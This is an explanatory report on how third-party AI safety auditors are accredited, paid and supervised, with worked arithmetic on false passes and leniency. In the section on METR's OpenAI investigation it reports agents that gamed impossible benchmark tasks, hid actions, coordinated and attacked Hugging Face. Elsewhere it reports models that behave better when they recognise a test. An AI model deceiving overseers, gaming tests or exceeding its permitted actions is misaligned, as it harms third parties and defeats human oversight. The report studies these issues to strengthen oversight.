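# Accreditation and oversight of third-party AI safety auditors

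## What an AI safety audit certifies and how a certificate can be wrong

In an AI safety audit, an outside party checks an AI developer's safety claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants have long done something similar for company accounts, and product inspectors for medical devices. The practice is new for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, financial statements or food supply chains.

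Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. But no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of such a company involves, as Krywko reported that same month in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Anyone told that a model passed an independent audit therefore has to ask what the auditor checked and how often such auditors are wrong.

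### From a safety claim to the body that approves the auditor

Suppose a developer called Northgate is about to release a model and claims that the model cannot give a novice useful help in making a biological weapon. Northgate's staff based this claim on an evaluation, a technical test of what a model can do or tends to do. They asked the model several hundred questions about laboratory work and had biologists grade the answers. So far, the only evidence is the company's own. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said it is standard practice for companies to write their own tests and grade themselves (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

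Northgate now hires an auditing firm, Harrow. Under the definition in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of this trade, an audit consists of gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets requirements that someone fixed beforehand. Harrow may use Northgate's evaluation as evidence, or run a better one. It may also interview staff, read the minutes of the release meeting and confirm that the model Northgate tested is the model it plans to sell. (Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to any analysis of a model or of the organisation behind it, so in their vocabulary a look at the minutes counts too.)

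If Harrow is satisfied, it issues a certificate. Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who acts on the developer's behalf and under its control does first-party work, even if the consultant is employed by a separate company. The same standard distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. Harrow can be fully independent of Northgate in law and still lack impartiality because it wants Northgate to pass.

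Accreditation can give people a reason to believe Harrow. It is a formal finding by a higher body that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial enough to do a specific kind of work. The finding covers only that kind of work, so accreditation to certify information security would not show that Harrow can judge a biological-weapons evaluation. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pointed out that companies had no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust in which areas.

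A government can also approve Harrow itself, by designation or licence, whether or not Harrow is accredited. Designation often matters because of its legal effect. The British Standards Institution, a large certifier, already sells assessments of biometric AI that follow the procedure in the European Union's AI Act. Until a government designates it, those assessments only help clients prepare and cannot serve as the formal certification, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Registration is weaker than designation. California has legislated for both, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Every firm that sells a covered AI audit will have to register its contact details, its credentials and a description of its services and procedures. Firms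 that want the state's endorsement can apply for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI developers.

The chain of oversight has to end somewhere. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditation body may draw its authority from a government, contracts or market acceptance. If it has only market acceptance, its authority depends on its reputation.

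### Compliance, adequacy and the safety of a model

Harrow's certificate could mean quite different things depending on what Northgate hired it to check.

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a document in which the company commits to test for certain dangers and to respond in certain ways if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). A compliance review establishes whether the company kept to its framework, for example whether Northgate ran the biology test before release and whether the right executive signed off. An outsider can settle much of this from records and interviews. Vague commitments are harder to audit. Homewood and colleagues cite an Anthropic provision under which the company "may" consult outside experts before its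 final decisions, which no auditor can find the company has breached because it doesn't require any consultation. The annual audit in Illinois is also a compliance audit, in which the auditor checks the developer, including its internal controls, against the obligations in the statute.

An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to contain the risk. Northgate's framework might call for a written quiz where a competent biologist would want a supervised laboratory trial. Northgate would then pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review. Adequacy is much harder to audit because the auditor needs a standard from outside the company, and for most frontier risks nobody has agreed on one.

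Most people take a certificate to support the claim that a particular model is safe. The closest example of testing that claim is a pair of reviews by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, of Anthropic's case for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In March METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model acting against its developer's intentions was "very low but not negligible", but was less satisfied with the tests behind that conclusion. The model might recognise a test and behave better during it, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR's confidence also rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that an auditor deciding before release would not have.

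The other review concerned Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development, which rested partly on a staff survey. In May METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument. The survey was small and coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own evaluations, persuaded it. Whether a claim is true and whether the developer has shown it to be true are separate findings. METR could report both because it wrote a reasoned opinion, whereas a certificate limited to "pass" or "fail" could have reported only one.

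The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which an outsider examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, in which the outsider applies independent methods. A confirmatory assessment is cheaper, but if Northgate's quiz was the wrong test, Harrow can confirm that Northgate ran it correctly and still learn nothing about the danger.

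None of these attestations implies another. A developer can skip a required test on a model that happens to be harmless, or fully follow a good framework and still release a dangerous model because the evaluation missed something. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They also grade audits into assurance levels by how much the auditor accepts without verification.

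### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a certificate given to a client that does not meet the requirements, and a false fail is a refusal to certify a client that does. (Homewood and colleagues call a false pass a "false positive", which can confuse readers used to medical tests, where a positive result means the doctor found something wrong.) The fewer of these errors an auditor makes, the more reliable it is.

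If an auditor has 100 clients, 80 sound and 20 faulty, and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones, it refuses 4 sound clients and certifies the other 76. The share of its certificates that are wrong then depends on how many of the 20 faulty clients it catches.

| Faulty clients caught | Faulty clients certified | Sound clients certified | All certificates | False share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
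| 95% | 1 | 76 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 60% | 8 | 76 | 84 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 18 | 76 | 94 | 19.1% |

Without an audit, a buyer who picks a client at random has a 20% chance of picking a faulty one. If the auditor catches only 10% of faults, insisting on a certificate lowers that chance to just 19%, so the certificate gives the buyer almost no information. The auditor's refusals are also unreliable. It fails six of every 100 clients, and four of those six are sound.

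In general, if *b* is the share of clients that are faulty, *c* the share of faulty clients the auditor catches and *f* the share of sound clients it wrongly fails, then

false share of certificates = *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

When *c* equals *f*, the right-hand side equals *b*. An auditor that fails faulty and sound clients at the same rate provides no information about which clients are faulty.

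The formula also explains why outsiders find auditors hard to judge. If 5 clients in 100 are faulty and an auditor catches 60% of them, about 2% of its certificates are false. That is slightly better than the rate for an auditor that catches 90% in a market where 20 clients in 100 are faulty, so the weaker auditor looks stronger because it has better clients. Pass rates mislead in the same way, since a 94% pass rate could reflect a lax auditor or an honest industry. Telling these apart requires a back-check, a second, independent measurement of something the auditor has already reported on. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen clients, too few to estimate a false-pass rate, and most of what researchers know about such rates comes from older audit markets with thousands of clients.

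The two errors also hurt different people. A false fail hurts the client, who knows about it and will complain, while a false pass hurts whoever relied on the certificate, and they may never find out. A false pass can even help the client in court, because under one of California's new laws an audit can reduce a company's liability for harm its AI causes. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A high rate of false passes is one way this could happen.

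### When leniency pays

Suppose Harrow discovers that Northgate skipped part of its biology test. Harrow can fail Northgate or look away. Write *p* for the chance that it loses Northgate as a client after a fail, *V* for the value of Northgate's future work, *d* for the chance that someone discovers a false pass, and *L* for what Harrow loses if they do. Leniency pays when

*p* × *V* > *d* × *L*.

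Suppose that failing a client gives Harrow a 50% chance of losing future work worth $4 million, and that leniency has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would cost Harrow $20 million. The expected cost of honesty is then 0.5 × $4 million = $2 million, and the expected cost of leniency is 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million, so leniency is cheaper. If the chance of discovery rises to 20%, the expected cost of leniency becomes $4 million and honesty is cheaper. The two costs are equal when the chance of discovery is 10%.

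Each of these quantities depends on how the market is set up. *p* is high in the client-pays model, where the audited party chooses and pays its auditor, and should drop sharply if someone else chooses. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. *V* grows when the auditor also sells the client consulting or model testing, a conflict that Homewood and colleagues single out. They add that the pressure may be stronger on small auditors, since one large client can provide most of their income. They also note that companies tend to want auditors with a good reputation, which gives auditors a reason to protect theirs. This does offset the pressure, but it is part of *L*, which applies only once someone discovers the false pass.

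There is reason to think that *d* × *L* is small for the gravest AI risks. A model that could help a bioterrorist may never be used by one, in which case the false pass goes undetected. If a bioterrorist does use it, the damage may far exceed what a court could recover from a firm of forty people, since an auditor can lose no more than its assets.

The inequality is crude because it assumes that Harrow knows Northgate is faulty and decides purely by calculation. The pressure probably works mostly on doubtful findings, where auditors can easily defend a lenient reading, even to themselves. Some of the pressure is also social rather than financial. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries about evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go to the Friday drinks, until the people they are supposed to criticise are almost their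 friends.

### Errors that an honest auditor makes

An auditor with no reason to be lenient can still issue false passes. These need different remedies from false passes caused by leniency, so it helps to distinguish the two.

Some auditors lack the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues compared the kinds of firm that might review a safety framework and found these skills spread across them. The big accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but know little about frontier AI, while evaluation firms such as METR know frontier AI well but know less about compliance reviews. The obvious remedy is a joint team. On some questions, though, the whole field lacks the skill. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they take the user to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to people who appeared to work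 at AI labs tended to be more cautious. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that this no longer shows in newer models' visible reasoning and that nobody really knows how to solve the problem.

Other auditors lack access to staff and internal records. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", the researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. Chiodo says that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, because auditors primarily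 need people.

Some certificates are correct when issued but wrong a month later, because developers retrain models and change the software and safeguards around them. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading "within days or weeks", and propose that each conclusion carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. Developers have an interest in conclusions that last longer. In a 2025 pilot report that METR (2025) reviewed, Anthropic argued that its assessment of sabotage risk from two Claude models also applied to future models within a stated scope. That may be reasonable if the scope is narrow, but someone then has to check that each new model falls within it. Older certification schemes address outdated certificates through surveillance, meaning repeated checks while the certificate is valid, and through the certifier's power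 to suspend or withdraw it.

These causes produce different patterns of errors. A lenient auditor issues many false passes and hardly any false fails, while an unskilled one makes both kinds of error. If the problem is that certificates are out of date, the errors are concentrated among the oldest ones. An auditor without access tends to look lenient because it reports no fault where it could not see one. A regulator who finds a run of false passes should therefore check what the auditor was able to examine before accusing it of anything.

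### Four questions to put to any auditing arrangement

1. **Who approves and supervises the auditor?** Approval at the start screens for competence. Supervision afterwards raises *d*, the chance of discovery, and the power to withdraw approval raises *L*. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" on the pattern of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. An approval that nobody revisits does little for either quantity.

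2. **Who chooses the auditor, and who pays it?** These can come apart: a regulator could assign auditors at random and still send the developer the bill. Choice works mainly on *p*, payment on *V*. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, heard from commenters that formal rules on independence may not be enough, because those who pay can capture an auditor who satisfies every rule.

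3. **How many auditors compete?** Theory does not settle whether more is better. With many rivals a client can easily replace a strict auditor, which pushes *p* up. With very few, each client is worth more to its auditor, and a supervisor may hesitate to shut down a firm that the market cannot replace.

4. **Who is able to do the work?** Chiodo would have an audit team mirror the development team role for role, and most people with those skills already work for developers or could. NTIA saw that strict credentials and strict independence rules each shrink the pool further, and that demand for people who satisfy both could outstrip supply. A government that sets the bar where it ought to be may find nobody standing above it.

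## The organisations that test frontier AI and who pays them

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most organisations that tested frontier models had the same access as ordinary users. A few also had access to information that developers keep private, usually under confidential contracts negotiated one at a time. These contracts gave the developer a large say in what the evaluators tested, when they tested it and what they could publish.

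### METR, Apollo Research and the government testers

METR, which accepted the conclusions of two Anthropic risk reports but criticised the evidence behind them, is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies, though they give it extensive free use of their models. Its donors include foundations, the AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests advanced models) and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*, a machine-written news summary, puts METR's share at about $17 million.

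METR has become stricter about donations from AI developers' employees. Barnes, who runs METR, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual lab employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier company makes or directs.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against the people who build and use them, charges for its work. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and says it generally asks clients for the market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the result and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation.

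Apollo Research began as a philanthropic project with a startup grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. It gave growing demand for its evaluations as a reason, and said that a separate team would build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). According to Luthien, a company making the same change, Apollo reserved two board seats for independent directors to protect its mission.

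The product business creates a conflict of interest that Apollo's rules on evaluation contracts don't cover. If Northgate pays Harrow $500,000 for an audit and $3 million for monitoring software, a harsh audit puts $3.5 million of business at risk, seven times the audit fee alone. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between assurance and other services for this reason. A separate product team helps, since the people who write the audit don't have to sell the software, but both teams still work for a company that would lose the revenue.

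METR's policy avoids this but leaves METR dependent on donors, and donations can also come largely from one source. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that this non-profit, which measures AI capabilities, received $22.7 million from a single funder in October 2026. Still, a foundation that wants accurate measurements has no obvious reason to prefer a favourable verdict on a particular model, whereas a developer does.

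Government testers do not need fees or donations. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test some models before release, and developers have given government institutes deeper access on a trial basis, including to models' written reasoning and internal documents. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that a government which both regulates and audits AI would hold too much power. Their argument is reasonable, but many of them work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR and Apollo.

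Private auditors are also short of specialists. METR named 25 technical staff on its website in November 2026. It promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but as a charity it has to pay them out of donations. Barnes has said that fundraising limits recruitment because AI companies' pay has risen so fast. METR's *Featured Research* page lists six partnership projects between the end of October 2025 and the end of August 2026, four of them on Anthropic alone. At that pace METR would need 20 months to complete one project on each of a dozen developers. Evaluators also draw on the same few people. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, when he worked on METR's largest investigation in August, and he was on METR's staff list by November.

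Outsiders also cannot easily count the evaluations these organisations carry out. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with on an unreleased model, and that they discuss it by codename. This protects trade secrets, but it also means that if a developer ended an engagement after an unwelcome early result, the public might never hear of it, and the published reviews would look more favourable than the full set.

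### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt took part as a METR contractor.

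The testers had questions to answer but no pass mark, so their work was not quite an audit. However, they published their working terms in unusual detail, and any auditor of a frontier developer has to negotiate the same terms.

METR and OpenAI agreed the scope on 29 July, the day after METR outlined what an independent investigation of such an incident could look like. Six of the seven agreed questions have close counterparts in that outline. They cover which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test, a possible cause outside OpenAI's own conduct, had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's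 safeguards and planned remedies worked.

Access improved as the work went on. On the first two-day visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method over-represents agents that attacked and misses agents that saw the plan and declined. The investigators noted the limits of their data in draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the message board.

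To test how complete the new set was, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had sent it. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it because some were cut short. An auditor who receives records from a client can seldom make such an estimate of what is missing.

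They still relied heavily on OpenAI. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They could request data but not search the company's systems themselves. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They also accepted the company's word that the transcripts were unredacted, as they saw no evidence otherwise.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators needed the credits because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and no team of three could read more than a thousand of them in six days. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

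METR couldn't use the credits as income, so they are a poor bribe. But an evaluator that can't get them may be unable to do the work at all. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a whole audit at their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000. If METR had paid for its tokens, the computing bill alone would have fallen within that range.

A more serious weakness was that the investigators used the credits to do most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and described one plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms. The investigators spot-checked what they could and found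 no case of the model lying to them, but said that they could not rule it out. Using a rival developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to agree to share its confidential transcripts with a competitor.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The two sides agreed that the report would open with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acceptable description in the text. In that statement, METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. A footnote says that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that fear of discouraging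 developers from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls during drafting. The investigators nonetheless stand by their substantive conclusions.

That footnote shows that the arithmetic of leniency also applies to an unpaid evaluator. For METR, *V*, the value of the client's future business, is access. The evidence on *p*, the chance of losing the client after an unfavourable report, is thin but encouraging. At least one developer, Anthropic, kept working with METR after METR publicly criticised one of its risk reports in May, and METR has since published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

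A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, required by law if companies won't offer it. METR wants root cause investigations that go further than this one did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine which training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it, which METR accepts could take weeks or months. METR also sees a use for narrower inquiries that establish basic facts quickly. The August report is good evidence of what the agents did,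 but it gives no grounds for believing that OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate, because nobody asked the investigators to assess them.

### Who answers when the test goes wrong

The Hugging Face attack began with a faulty test. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, whose developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given these tasks. OpenAI had also put the agents in an environment that failed to keep them apart. The benchmark's developers and OpenAI were each responsible for one of these faults, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

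OpenAI was at least running this test itself. Suppose instead that Northgate hires Harrow, Harrow hires a cybersecurity specialist, and the specialist sets up the test environment badly. Northgate's model escapes and damages a hospital's records. Northgate will say that it supplied the model for testing under controlled conditions. The specialist will say that the model did something nobody had asked it to do. Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. This settles who is responsible for the verdict, but not who pays for the damage to the hospital's records.

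Their paper favours a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test in good faith. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, so full liability could drive them away from the most dangerous systems, where outside testing is most valuable. But to avoid a gap in which neither developer nor auditor is liable, it would limit the protection to auditors who follow established good practice. Whether Harrow's specialist was protected would depend on what good practice requires of a test environment. Someone has to write those requirements down before the accident, and a body that supervises auditors is the obvious candidate.

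Errors of analysis are harder to find. If GPT-5.6 Sol misread a set of transcripts and the investigators missed it, OpenAI might notice because it has the data, but it would have little reason to mention a mistake in its favour. Other researchers can't check because the transcripts are private. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which is effectively a back-check. This would work only if the developer had to preserve the evidence, including any model it had withdrawn from use.

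### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. A level measures confidence in the finding, not whether the finding is favourable to the developer, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Their dates are guesses made in January 2026, and those for the top two levels depend on large investments being made soon.

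| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What can still escape it | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | More of the system's workings, safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
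| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant decisions and communications, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

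If Northgate ran its biology test five times and reported only the most reassuring result, an AAL-1 audit could easily miss the other four runs, because Harrow would run its own tests over a few weeks but largely accept Northgate's account of its own work. At AAL-2, Harrow would repeat a sample of Northgate's evaluations and read the logs, and should catch the selective reporting. It would also confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get.

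Suppose Northgate has secretly trained a second, more dangerous model for internal use. AAL-2 would probably miss it, because auditors at that level assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, Harrow would have Northgate's computing accounts, and a large training run would leave a gap in them. Detecting a small one might require AAL-4, where several independently chosen teams inspect the hardware and informants can earn a reward. The designers of AAL-4 had arms-control treaties in mind, and think an agreement between the United States and China might one day need it.

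Current audits are at the bottom of this scale. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits, but admit that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. METR's investigation of OpenAI had unusually rich data, but it probably belongs at the same level because it lasted six days on site and relied on OpenAI's own statements at several points. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

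People most want an outside auditor to catch cheating by the client, but the two levels that can be reached soonest aren't designed to do that. AAL-2 should still find negligence and sloppiness, which are probably more common than fraud. However, a certificate at either level gives readers little information about a developer that is determined to deceive.

### Independence in a market of a dozen clients

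The paper's rules on independence also get stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds accreditation, varied sources of revenue, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay. The audits that are possible today fall below AAL-3, so the audited company may still pay for them. The paper acknowledges this weakness and calls for progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026.

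Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor should avoid depending on any single client for a material part of its revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. In frontier AI, these limits could create a monopoly. Suppose that twelve developers each hire one auditor at the same fee, and that the auditors do no other work. Two firms with six clients each would get 16.7% of their fees from every client, which exceeds both limits. Every auditor could comply only if a single firm took all twelve clients, each providing 8.3% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a higher threshold, or that auditors also serve other kinds of client.

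The proposed rules also make exceptions for people with scarce expertise. Many specialists in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit, often because they used to work there. Shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly, and excluding everyone who holds them could leave too few auditors. The rules would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the audited company but let other team members own them if they disclose it. Someone who has recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question but could not lead the audit.

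Disclosure is weak protection here. If Harrow's biologist owns $2 million of Northgate stock and a bad report would lower the price by 5%, reporting a problem would cost her $100,000, whether or not readers know about the shares. She may also be the only person on the team who can judge the biology, which would leave the lead auditor with no real way to overrule her. The paper considers the related danger that a lead auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work, and suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. Apollo's own rule, which removes anyone with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned, is stricter than the paper's.

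Evaluators have begun to write common rules. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum promotes and METR helped to develop, is the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It requires that evaluators' pay not depend on the result, that they disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and that they be free to choose their own methods. It also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, its scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication. The METR report on OpenAI discloses all four, so readers can decide how far to discount its findings. Such a standard makes weak evaluations easier to recognise but does little to stop developers from insisting on terms that weaken them.

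A standard also needs someone to enforce it. Brundage and colleagues propose starting with paid watchdogs that check whether published assessments follow AEF-1 and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. In the longer run, they want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with standards approved by government. This body would accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. To make capture harder, many of its board seats would go to people from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments would be able to appoint and remove members.

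This supervisor would need specialists who can tell a good audit of a frontier model from a bad one, and would be hiring from the same pool as the auditors and developers. The paper proposes a structure outside the civil service that can pay more than a government salary. It also proposes training academics as auditors, since graduate students and professors already have many of the technical skills and could use the income. Training academics is the only proposed remedy that would enlarge the pool much.

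### A pooled assessment fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose the assessors and pay them. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the leading companies of 2025, with capital spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set the conditions for becoming an assessor, and rotate assessors who had worked with the same company for a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

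At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of twelve developers would cost $12 million, which a single large company's contribution could cover. Money would not be the constraint even if the true cost were three times as high.

The fund should also remove much of the pressure on Harrow to be lenient, since Northgate could no longer replace it with a more lenient auditor. Harrow's income would depend on satisfying the fund, which can reward accuracy if it can measure it. Economists have tested pooled payment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, though together with other changes.

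The proposal leaves other pressures on assessors in place. The fund can assign Harrow to Northgate, but Northgate still decides which documents Harrow sees and which staff it meets. An assessor with a reputation for being difficult could receive its full fee and learn very little. METR's experience suggests that access matters more than money, since METR already refuses payment and still worries about its relationship with the companies. A fund would need contracts that specify access in advance, and some penalty for companies that don't provide it.

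Another problem is that contributions to the fund would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first capital. A company that disliked its assessments could stop contributing, which would put pressure on the fund instead of the assessor. The pressure would be weaker because losing one company would cost the fund only part of its income. But the fund could do little if several large contributors acted together, unless a law required them to pay.

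Finally, rotation requires enough assessors to rotate between. With two or three organisations able to do the work, each developer would soon be assigned the same one again, and every change would lose months of knowledge about how the company operates. The fund could bring in new assessors by offering steady work, which may turn out to be its most useful effect, but this would take some years.

### Evaluators inside the company

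The newest arrangement, embedding evaluators in AI companies, is meant to give them more access. Amodei proposed it in September, and Apollo Research then argued that nothing less would be enough. It said that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees, assess specific claims and report on them publicly.

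OpenAI's programme of embedded assessors, announced in November, is the first of its kind whose terms are partly known. In its post *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research says it is sending six evaluators for four months to look at training, evaluation and the use of models inside the company. It promises public reports, including on the limits of what its evaluators could see. If all six work full time, they will spend 24 person-months on the work, compared with the 18 person-days that METR's three investigators spent on site.

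More time and better access should help an evaluator catch a larger share of faults, and watching training as it happens lets the evaluator ask questions that METR had to leave out. But evaluators are scarce, and this approach places six of them, equivalent to about a quarter of METR's technical staff, at one developer. Covering a dozen developers on the same scale would take 72 evaluators.

The four-month pilot does not make Apollo more independent of OpenAI, and may make it less so. OpenAI decides which evaluators to admit and, if the pilot follows Apollo's usual terms, also pays them. Access at this depth is far more valuable to an evaluator than a single test before release, so Apollo will presumably want to continue when the pilot ends. It will be deciding how to word its conclusions at the same time, and could feel pressure to soften them. A longer term that the developer could not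 cut short would ease that pressure, as would a rule that someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators.

The main check on the evaluators is that their reports are published. Outsiders can read the reports and judge whether the stated limits are acceptable, but they can't tell whether an evaluator overlooked something it was free to examine. Finding that out would require a second team with the same access, which OpenAI would have to grant.

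## New York City's bias audits without approved auditors

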